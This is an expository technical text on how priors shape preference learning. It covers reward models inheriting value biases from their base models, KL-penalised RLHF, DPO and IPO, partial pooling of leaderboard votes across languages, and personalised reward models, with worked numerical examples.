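When many rewards fit the same labels, the one that training reaches depends partly on where training starts, so the starting model acts as a prior. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, its base model, which has learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains. The model that developers then train against those rewards also starts from a language model, called the reference model. The reference model acts as a prior too, since training starts there and a penalty usually keeps the trained model close to it.

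### Values inherited from the base model

Earlier work used reward models to score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". Another, built on Meta's Llama by the same developer with the same preference data, gave its highest scores to "Freedom".

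In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured such differences with word lists from psychology. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). Another covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers scored the words with ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, using 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

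For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

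On the second list, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. This evidence is weaker because, for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher whether asked for the best thing or the worst. The difference may therefore have more to do with the words than with any value.

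The ten models differed in size and training data as well as in their base. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing.

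They repeated this with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Changing the source of the data made little difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap from the Llama-based models persisted at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its biases too.

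The same difference appears before any reward training. Even in the base models, which are trained only to predict text, agency words rank higher among Llama's likely answers than among Gemma's. In all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models the researchers compared, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" was more typical of Llama than "Love" was, and the gap generally grew with model size.

A hundred thousand comparisons is a lot of data to need to overcome a prior. Probably few of them concerned love or freedom, so the data on this point were sparse even though the dataset was large. With only 10,000 labels, the choice of base model should matter more. How much it matters for finished products is less clear, because the study measured scores for short answers, not the behaviour of language models trained on those scores.

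### A lean towards the base model's answers

Reward models also tend to rank text written by their own base model higher. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them with reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama). The answers probably varied in quality, but every reward model scored the same ones, so any difference between the rankings came from the reward models.

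Each group of reward models ranked its own family's answers higher than the other groups did. The difference was slight but statistically significant, and it held when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which included answers from a Tulu model, also ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on another dataset did. A test whose answers all came from one family would therefore favour some reward models, which is one reason the researchers used answers from many models.

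Reward models also inherit useful abilities from their base models. With the same preference data, reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 64.9 on the benchmark when they started from the pretrained version and 72.8 when they started from the version trained to follow instructions. In mathematics, a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 71.6, ahead of one ten times its size built on Llama, and it would not have learned that much mathematics from the labels alone.

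### The optimum under a KL penalty

The second prior enters when a developer trains a language model to earn high rewards. Let πref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to some prompt, and π(y) the probability after training. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖πref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/πref(y))

It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The developer looks for the π that maximises

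Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π‖πref)

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

The solution takes three steps. First, combine the two sums into one:

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (πref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

Second, let Z be the sum of πref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define

π*(y) = πref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes these probabilities add up to one. Third, substitute π* into the combined sum, which becomes

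β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The best model is therefore π*, the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β).

For two answers, this is easier to read in log-odds:

log(π*(B)/π*(A)) = log(πref(B)/πref(A)) + (r(B) − r(A))/β

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, while people prefer B by 60 to 40. A reward model that has learned this preference exactly scores B higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. The reference model's log-odds favour A by ln 9, or 2.20. After optimisation with a KL penalty of weight β, the log-odds of B are the reward difference divided by β, minus 2.20. With β = 0.1, they are 4.05 − 2.20 ≈ 1.86, so the tuned model gives B more often. With β = 0.5, they are 0.81 − 2.20 = −1.39, so it still gives A more often.

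| β | How often the trained model gives B |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 14% |
| very large | 10% |

The majority's choice becomes the model's usual answer only if β is below 0.18. All the rows use the same votes and reward model.

### Reading the reference as a prior

The log-odds equation has the form of Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the weight of the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the whole procedure should be seen this way, with πref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. When β is 0.1, the 60–40 split counts as ten separate pieces of evidence, each favouring B by three to two.

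Their main argument is that, without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the text with the highest reward, even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarisation and code, where models trained only for reward wrote less fluent and less varied text. On the Bayesian view, the penalty makes the target a distribution over answers rather than a single answer.

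Unlike the priors on leaderboard scores, this prior does not weaken as votes accumulate. Whether B wins 60 votes out of 100 or 60,000 out of 100,000, its reward lead is 0.41, and the trained model gives B 20% of the time at β = 0.5. More votes make the reward more accurate, but only the developer can change how much the reward counts against the reference model.

The right share for B is not obvious. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes that on questions of opinion a model should give each answer about as often as people prefer it, so B should get 60%. In the example, β = 0.16 happens to achieve this, but a prompt with a different reference probability would need another β. Small values of β exaggerate majorities even when the reference is neutral. If the reference gave A and B equal probability, the model would choose B 60% of the time at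 β = 1 but 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the model had moved a set distance from its reference. At the same distance, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the fitted reward but not on the true reward.

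### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for π* also makes it possible to train on votes without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/πref(y)) + β · log Z

Z is impossible to calculate in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Let h be the distance that training has moved the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one:

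h = log(π(preferred)/π(rejected)) − log(πref(preferred)/πref(rejected))

The predicted chance that a person makes this choice is then σ(βh), and the loss for one vote is

−log σ(βh)

This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). With 60 votes for B and 40 for A, the loss is lowest when βh = ln(60/40), which gives the same percentages as in the table above.

In an early test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β, so DPO may have done better with more tuning.

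When developers reuse someone else's votes, the reference should ideally be the model that wrote the answers. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model to imitate the preferred answers and use it as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the data, but it uses each vote twice, first to form the prior and then to update it.

### How one-sided labels cancel the penalty

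If a pair has only one vote, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, as the reward model's loss does on a single label. β multiplies h but does not limit its growth. In the example, training on a single vote for B would eventually raise B from 10% to nearly 100% at any β. With a hundred votes split 60–40 and β = 0.5, B rises only to 20%. A single vote would go to A 40% of the time, and training would then push B towards zero.

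Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty weakens as votes become more one-sided, and has no effect on the final model when votes are unanimous. When there are only a few voters, they can easily be unanimous by chance.

They also explain why training with a separate reward model may be safer. In practice, developers stop or restrain reward training before the rewards diverge, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty works normally. If reward training stops when B's reward leads by 2.2, the language model would give B 90% of the time at β = 0.5 and 50% at β = 1, so β still matters. DPO loses this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

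Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three possible answers and one vote per pair, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The reference model gave all three equal probability. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on a at every penalty strength they tested. They expect the opposite error, in which the probability of an answer that lost its only comparison goes to zero, to be more common in real data.

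### IPO's bounded gap

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

(h − 1/(2β))²

Going past the target now costs as much as falling short of it, so a single vote moves the log-odds by 1/(2β) and no further. If a share p of voters prefer B, the best h for B over A is (2p − 1)/(2β). Applied to the same reference model as before, the two methods give B these final probabilities:

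| Votes | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for B, 0 for A | 100% | 100% | 94% | 23% |
| 60 for B, 40 for A | 87% | 20% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 for B, 0 for A | 100% | 100% | 94% | 23% |

IPO keeps the model near its reference when β is large, which DPO fails to do in the first row. But the first and third rows are identical. IPO limits how far any set of votes can move the model, however many votes there are. A single vote for B moves the IPO model further than a hundred votes split 60–40.

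The bound can also be too tight. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2β) in log-odds, a perfect IPO fit still gives that answer the higher probability. In the example, this happens whenever β is above 0.23. At β = 0.5, even a thousand unanimous votes leave A at 77%. The bound is useful if the only available vote was a fluke, but it also keeps training from correcting a real flaw in the reference.

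The theory behind IPO is stronger than its original evidence, which came from small simulations, not language models. Developers have since used IPO on language models. For example, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adapts it for safety training and gives the same reason, that DPO's unbounded reward can overwhelm the penalty.

### β in real training runs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls 0.1 the standard starting value of β for DPO and recommends 0.2 for noisy data. At the optimum in the example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 would by itself lower B from 87% to 46%. Published experiments often find much smaller effects. *TrueBrief* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter summarising model at five values of β from 0.2 to 0.6. Its faithfulness score stayed between 0.634 and 0.651 and showed no steady trend, with the best result at 0.5.

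*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) also found only modest differences between values of β in paraphrase detection, with 0.2 performing best. The paper attributes this to a smaller β weakening the preference signal and a larger one making updates too aggressive, which is the reverse of the usual explanation.

Both accounts can be right, at different stages of training. The slope of the DPO loss is β · (1 − σ(βh)), so training takes bigger steps at first when β is larger. Suppose there is one vote for B, and each pass adds a tenth of this slope to h. After 100 passes, B's probability has risen from 10% to 15% with β = 0.1 but to 42% with β = 0.5. After 100,000 passes, the smaller β gives the larger h, about 46 with β = 0.1 compared with 16 with β = 0.5. In practice, most training uses optimisers that rescale their steps, which should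 reduce the early difference. Still, a developer who raises β to be cautious and then trains briefly may get less caution than expected.

Values of β are not comparable between versions of the loss either. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, used β = 5, fifty times the standard value, but its loss divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. For two answers of 500 tokens, this is the same as ordinary DPO with β = 0.01. The developers kept β fixed and varied the learning rate and the number of comparisons. More training improved performance up to a point that depended on the task, then made it worse.

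Depending on the settings, training can improve a model or make it much worse. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length on a customer-service agent. One combination improved its results on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another lowered the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the agent much worse at airline and retail tasks it could previously do.

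The usual training measures did not reliably show which settings were harmful, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers. Suppose the reference gives the preferred and rejected answers 10% each, and training reduces them to 5% and 0.1%. The gap has grown by 3.9 in favor of the preferred answer, but the model now gives that answer half as often. The other 14.9 percentage points have gone to answers that nobody compared. The study found that an increase in the preferred answer's probability over the reference was a better criterion for choosing a version of the model than the size of the gap or the accuracy.

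### Changing the reference

Replacing the reference can have as large an effect as changing β. If the reference in the example gave A and B 50% each, the trained model at β = 0.5 would give B 69% of the time instead of 20%.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested a weaker penalty for departing from the reference model, and a stronger reference model, on models with 7 billion parameters. Weakening the penalty generally helped until it became too weak. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that tuning β, which sets the penalty's strength, raised the score of one of these models, Mistral, from 12.36 to 16.25 on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of answer quality. A stronger reference raised it to 20.25. A reference from a less compatible model, Llama 3, gave poorer results. The stronger reference had already been through preference training,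 so some of the last gain may have come from that earlier preference data rather than the new data.

Another option is to leave the reference out. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists several methods that do so. The reason it gives is that the reward implied by DPO is poorly calibrated for answers the reference almost never writes. If training raises the probability of such an answer from one in a billion to one in ten million, its implied reward at β = 0.1 rises by 0.46. DPO would then predict that people choose it 61% of the time over an answer whose probability had not changed, although the model would still almost never write it. But dropping πref from the DPO formula has the same effect as using a reference that gives every text equal probability, so it is also a choice of prior, much like a flat prior on scores, and training still starts from some language model.

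The two priors in this section can also interact. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model against 17 reward models, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Three of the runs show the pattern:

| Base of the reward model | Reward model's benchmark score | Picking the best of 16 answers | After training against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
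| Tulu, a less accurate version | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last two columns use different sets of tests. The Llama-based reward model was the most accurate of the three and the best at picking answers, but training against it barely helped. A smaller β did not close the gap. The researchers therefore recommend building the reward model from the same lineage as the model it will train, though they did not establish why the mismatch is so harmful.

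Lowering β to reduce the influence of the reference model's bias increases the influence of the reward model's bias, and the two models can share the same bias. Christian and colleagues point out that a base model's values can persist through the reward model, which inherits them, as well as through the KL penalty. Suppose that in the two-answer example the reward model shares the reference model's bias toward A and overrates A by 0.2, or 35 Elo points. This would be hard to notice on a benchmark, since the predicted preference for B falls only from 60% to 55%. With β = 0.1, however, the error is multiplied by ten during training, and the trained model gives B 46% of the time instead of 87%.

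## Small categories and new users

Someone looking for the best model for Thai, or training a reward model for one particular user, has few votes from that group or person but a great many from other people. Partial pooling uses both, by mixing the group's own result with the result for everyone:

pooled estimate = w · (group's own estimate) + (1 − w) · (overall estimate)

w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The weight has the same form as the earlier correction for lucky variants, but is applied to groups. Here s is the standard error of the group's own estimate, and τ is the assumed standard deviation of the true differences between groups. If τ is zero, every group gets the overall result, and if τ is infinite, only the group's own votes count.

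### Forty votes in one language

Suppose model X leads model Y by 50 Elo points overall, but Y wins 26 of their 40 direct votes in one language. That is a lead of 108 points for Y, with a standard error of about 58. If τ is 30, the 40 votes get a weight of 0.213, and X's lead in this language is

0.213 · (−108) + 0.787 · 50 ≈ 16 points

If τ is 80, the weight is 0.659 and Y leads by 54 points instead.

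| Assumed spread τ | Weight on the 40 votes | Leader with 40 votes | Leader with 400 votes, same split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | X by 50 | X by 50 |
| 30 | 21% | X by 16 | Y by 65 |
| 39 | 31% | tie | Y by 79 |
| 80 | 66% | Y by 54 | Y by 100 |
| infinite | 100% | Y by 108 | Y by 108 |

The pooled estimates are uncertain too. At τ = 30, there is still a 27% chance that Y is better in this language, and at τ = 80, there is about a one-in-eight chance that X is better.

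Other languages provide some evidence about τ. If the gap between X and Y had a standard deviation of 65 points across 20 languages with 40 votes each, subtracting the variance due to random error would leave 65² − 58², or about 30², giving an estimate of about 30 for τ. But with only 20 languages, values from 0 to 48 are within one standard error of that estimate, and the leader changes at 39.

### Who gains and who loses from pooling

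Pooling lowers the average error. If τ really is 30, an estimate from a language's own 40 votes is off from the true gap by about 58 points, the overall result is off by 30, and the mixture of the two is off by 27. If τ is 80, the three errors are 58, 80 and 47.

The case against it is that the remaining error falls mostly on unusual groups. The weight depends on how many votes a group has, not on how different it is. If a group's true gap lies d points from the average, the pooled estimate is off by (1 − w) · d on average, and the group would do better with its own votes alone whenever

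d > √(s² + 2τ²)

With τ = 30 that is 72 points, which should affect only about one language in 60 if the differences follow a normal curve. But if Y's true lead in a language is 108 points, the pooled estimate wrongly ranks X above Y 91% of the time, compared with 3% for the 40 votes alone. Collecting more votes from such groups helps, and so does pooling them with similar groups rather than with everyone.

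### Rankings by language and category

An analyst can pool a whole ranking by applying the squared penalty from the earlier sections to each model's distance from its overall score instead of from zero. A model with no votes in a language then keeps its overall score. Fitting each category separately, with no penalty, is the same as setting τ to infinity.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, concluded that a single ranking hides strong disagreement between groups. They used 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages, to fit one overall ranking and 388 others, one for each language, language family, task and combination of these with at least 50 votes.

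A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability. The overall ranking gave the winner a 70% chance or better in only about a tenth of the votes. At a looser threshold, it covered 21% of votes, while a set of five rankings covered 96%. Individual models' ranks also changed a lot. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic language family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

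These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers measured coverage on the same votes they used for fitting. It takes at least 51 votes to link 52 models, so the smallest groups can't determine a full ranking. Even if 50 votes spread evenly over 52 models were all coin tosses, a fit without a penalty could make the outcomes of more than 40 of those votes look nearly certain. A vote limits the gap between two models' scores only if it is part of a loop of wins, and 50 votes form few loops.

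The 96% has a similar explanation. A ranking with enormous gaps predicts almost every vote with near certainty, whether or not the prediction is right. Five random rankings of this kind would each be right about half the time, and at least one would be right on 1 − (1/2)⁵ of the votes, or 97%. One of the five-ranking sets consisted of Thai, creativity in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic and domain knowledge in Romanian, which seem unlikely to be the five main kinds of Arena voter.

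Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out because someone else voted the other way on the same pair, though in their abstract they give the figure as nearly two-thirds. This would happen even if everyone shared the same preferences. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the 36 votes for B cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72 votes cancel in total. They also calculate that the 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place gives the higher-ranked model a 53% chance of winning, but on the Elo scale the chance is 57%.

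Their comparison with random groups of votes is more persuasive. Rankings for random groups had much smaller gaps between models than rankings for languages did. But small groups produce large gaps by chance, and the paper does not say how large the random groups were. Preferences may well differ by language, but testing this requires predicting votes that were not used to fit the rankings. The researchers acknowledge that some groups have too few comparisons for a meaningful order, and that without voters' identities they can't separate disagreement between people from noise.

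Later work can also build on noisy category rankings. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) simulates a mixed population by treating each Arena category's ranking as the typical preference of one group, so any error in a ranking becomes part of that group's simulated preferences.

### Rankings for single questions

SQL questions make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so a separate SQL ranking would require at least half a million votes across all prompts. Their Prompt-to-Leaderboard network scores every model on each question, so it doesn't need a separate fit for each category. They built it from a pretrained language model and trained it on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 models.

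The network pools votes by using the same weights to compute scores for every question, so a vote on one SQL question also changes the scores for similar ones. If it gave each model the same score on every question, it would produce an ordinary leaderboard. The paper describes no explicit penalty on the scores. The shared network, its pretraining, and stopping after one pass through the data restrain them instead. Nobody chooses a value of τ, and a reader can't tell how much of a question's ranking comes from votes on similar questions.

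This appears to work. On 41,507 votes kept out of training, the network improved on the average leaderboard by several times as much as that leaderboard improved on guessing. This result is much better evidence that preferences depend on the question than the 96% figure is.

The network can also rank models for a whole set of questions, such as one company's past queries. After 100 to 250 questions, its rankings for Chinese and for mathematics settled close to the rankings from actual votes. Both are large categories, so rare categories may need more questions.

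To combine questions, Frick and colleagues average the predicted chances of winning and fit new scores to them. Averaging the scores instead can give a different winner. Suppose A leads B by 4 in log-odds on one question and trails by 1 on each of three others. The average score puts A ahead by 0.25, or 43 Elo points. But A's chances of winning are 98%, 27%, 27% and 27%, an average of 45%, which puts B ahead by 37 points. The methods disagree because a chance of winning can't exceed 100%, so a lead of 4 raises the average chance only slightly more than a lead of 3 would.

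The team also tested the network as a router, which sends each question to the model with the highest predicted score. On Arena, all four router sizes scored above the best single model they could choose from. The best router, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 1,389 against that model's 1,364, enough to win about 54% of votes between the two. It also beat two larger versions, which the researchers attributed to chance. The advantage over single models mostly disappeared on LiveBench, a test with objectively correct answers, where the largest router scored 59.3 and the best single model 59.2.

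### One reward for people who disagree

Most reward models have no information about who cast each vote, so training combines everyone's preferences into one reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the resulting order follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others:

B(a) = average of P(a beats b) over the other answers b

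The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a squared penalty, and a separate reward for each answer. In the earlier equation for a penalised score, an answer's actual share of wins equals its predicted share plus a positive multiple of its reward. Both terms rise with the reward, so the answer with the larger share of wins must have the larger reward.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. Without C in the data, A would come first. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can change the winner without changing anyone's preferences. Ranking B first may be a good compromise here, since the minority likes A least.

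A strong minority preference can also disappear. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 20 units. Showing it is better on average, with a mean benefit of 0.2 · 20 − 0.8 · 1 = 3.2 units. But if everyone votes for what benefits them, a response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons and gets a reward 1.39 below the alternative, no matter how much the low-income students gain.

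The same work proves that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. People would also have to report how much an answer matters to them, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. The researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Developers can at least detect this kind of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer, then measured how much of the total variation came from differences between answers. This share was 0.89 when raters judged only helpfulness and 0.77 when they judged only harmlessness, but 0.53 when the data mixed both. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to get around safety training. In one version of the new models,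 ranking answers by a very low quantile of their distributions reduced this to 13%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%.

### Learning a user's type from a few answers

Personalised reward models keep votes from different people apart but still share information between them. In Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, each user has a hidden vector z, a list of numbers that stands for that person's tastes. The method (VPL) works in three steps:

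1. One network reads a few of the user's choices and outputs a normal distribution over z.
2. Another network takes an answer and a value of z and gives a reward.
3. Training makes the rewards predict the user's other choices, minus β times the KL divergence between the distribution over z and a normal prior.

In principle, a user who has made no choices gets the prior, and so something close to the population's reward. Each choice then moves the distribution away from it. How quickly it should move depends on how common the user's type is. Suppose there are two types of user, and each answer points to the right type 75% of the time:

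| Answers, all pointing to type 2 | Chance of type 2 if half of users are | Chance of type 2 if 5% of users are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 75% | 14% |
| 2 | 90% | 32% |
| 3 | 96% | 59% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 93% |

In the last column, a typical user gets a suitable reward model from the start, while an unusual user has to give three consistent answers before the system favours the right type. This is again a drawback of pooling, but the benefits outweigh it if most users really are type 1.

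Poddar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty. With eight answers from each user, a small version predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single shared reward. But they kept only pairs of responses on which the two types of user disagreed, so no shared reward could have done much better than 50%. With four types, who agreed more often, the scores were 61.5% and 53.5%. With one type, the two methods scored almost the same.

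When the researchers reversed a quarter of a user's answers, the method still beat the shared reward, and when they reversed half, the two did about equally well. The network had apparently learned to fall back on average rewards when answers conflicted. The prior doesn't explain this result, since β was zero in these language experiments. The network won't necessarily do the same for a user who has given no answers.

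### Mixing a few shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, limit how much users can differ in a simpler way. They train several basis rewards on everyone's votes and describe each user by a set of weights:

reward for user i = wi1 · R1 + wi2 · R2 + … + wiB · RB

Each user's weights on the basis rewards are zero or more and add up to one. One basis reward might favour detail and another brevity, though training produces them without labels. The researchers used cross-validation to choose the number of basis rewards, between 2 and 50. For a new user, the model has to learn only the weights. This approach is called low-rank because a few basis rewards describe all users.

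| Data | Choices per new user | Shared reward | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, real users from many countries | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |
| PersonalLLM, simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, real raters | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |

The rows use different data, so comparing them doesn't show how much extra choices help. Within each dataset, LoRe's accuracy rose steadily as users made more choices, while VPL's barely changed. On PRISM, VPL did worse than no personalisation for new users, but slightly better than the shared reward for people in its training data. The comparison doesn't include a version that gives everyone the same average weights, so some of LoRe's impressive ten-point gain from four choices may come from how the researchers trained the basis rewards.

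LoRe fits a new user's weights without a prior. Before the user makes any choices, every set of weights fits equally well, so the software's starting values determine the user's weights. After one choice, the best fit puts all the weight on whichever basis reward most strongly favours the chosen answer. A penalty for moving away from the average user's weights would turn this into partial pooling.

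A similar method needs only ten responses from a user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that people preferred the method's answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

### Where a new user's prior comes from

Newer systems make more use of earlier users' data before a new user has rated anything. CAPE, the system in Bose, Li and colleagues' *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), learns from earlier users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. People who want detailed explanations, for instance, often want worked examples too. CAPE uses these patterns to choose which questions to ask a new user and to infer the preferences it did not ask about. Even with simple models such as linear regression, it did much better than a system trained end to end by reinforcement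 learning.

If preferences for detail and for examples have a correlation of 0.6, we would predict that someone who wants detail two standard deviations more than average wants examples 1.2 standard deviations more than average. That is the best guess for most people, but it is wrong for someone who likes detail and hates examples. Asking about examples would correct the error, but a system that asks few questions may never ask about them.

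*P-GenRM* (2026) combines a user's own choices with those of similar users in a reward model of 8 billion parameters. In a cold-start test, its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general model of 235 billion parameters. This lead is very small. All the scores in the test are values that a ranking of six items can take, and the lead, summed over three topics, equals one swap of neighbouring items. A general model of the same size as P-GenRM scored 0.543, so the gain there was larger. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further than VPL by training the language model itself to adapt its answers to the user's vector.

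All these methods need data from earlier users, which a new service may not have. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) studies using a language model to supply the prior over a new user's preferences, and compares this with priors estimated from earlier users' choices. The language model's prior reflects what it has learned about people rather than the average of earlier users. A bias like the one that made some reward models favour "Love" and others "Freedom" could therefore shape a new user's first recommendations, and it would matter most for users who make few choices.

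## Testing whether a result depends on the prior

An analyst can usually find out whether a result depends on the prior, even though they can rarely prove that the prior is right. The tests below start with the one that takes the least work.

### Refitting over a range of widths

The first test is to refit the same votes with no prior and with several prior widths, such as standard deviations of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 Elo points, then search for the width at which two models swap places. Models A and B, discussed earlier, swap at 197 points. That is a plausible spread for a leaderboard, so their order depends on the prior.

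Suppose that, without a prior, model X scores 210 from 1,000 votes and model Y scores 200 from 10,000, both against opponents who score zero. The prior pulls X down more than Y, and Y overtakes X once the prior's standard deviation falls to 55 points. But a prior that narrow would put both models more than three and a half standard deviations above its centre, so no reasonable width puts Y first. X may still not be the better model, because its score has a margin of error of about ±26 points. Varying the prior's width only rules out that width as the reason for X's lead.

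Sweeping the prior's width can also miss a result that comes entirely from the prior. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks models from the verdicts of other language models, and allows each judge a bias for or against its own model family. In one of its examples, two models come from different families, each family supplies one judge, and both judges split their votes evenly. The models may be equally good and the judges fair, or the first model's true win rate could be 73%, with its own family's judge underrating it and the other judge favouring the second model. Both explanations give the same probability for every vote. A penalty that pulls the biases towards zero picks the first explanation at every width, so the sweep would show a stable tie. Votes from a judge of a third family would distinguish the two explanations.

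### Predicting held-out votes

The second test compares settings on votes kept out of the fit. The usual measure is log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the fitted model assigned to the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693.

Log loss can reveal a bad setting, but it often can't be used to choose between two good ones that rank different models first. Suppose one setting puts A 7 points ahead of B and another puts B 7 points ahead, so A's predicted chance of beating B is 51% under the first and 49% under the second. Even if the first is exactly right, its log loss on votes between A and B is only 0.0008 lower on average. It would take about 9,500 such votes for that difference to equal its margin of error, and an average pair on Arena has about 102. The difference is even harder to detect in the average over the whole leaderboard, because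 most votes involve neither model.

Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this on MT-Bench. When they fitted scores to the machine verdicts without allowing for each judge's preference for the first or second answer shown, claude-v1 came first. With that correction, GPT-4 came first, as it does in the human votes. When they used the uncorrected and corrected scores to predict 1,689 human votes, the log losses were 0.5687 and 0.5604. The difference of 0.0083 was statistically significant (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0140), but a reader could easily dismiss it as too small to matter.

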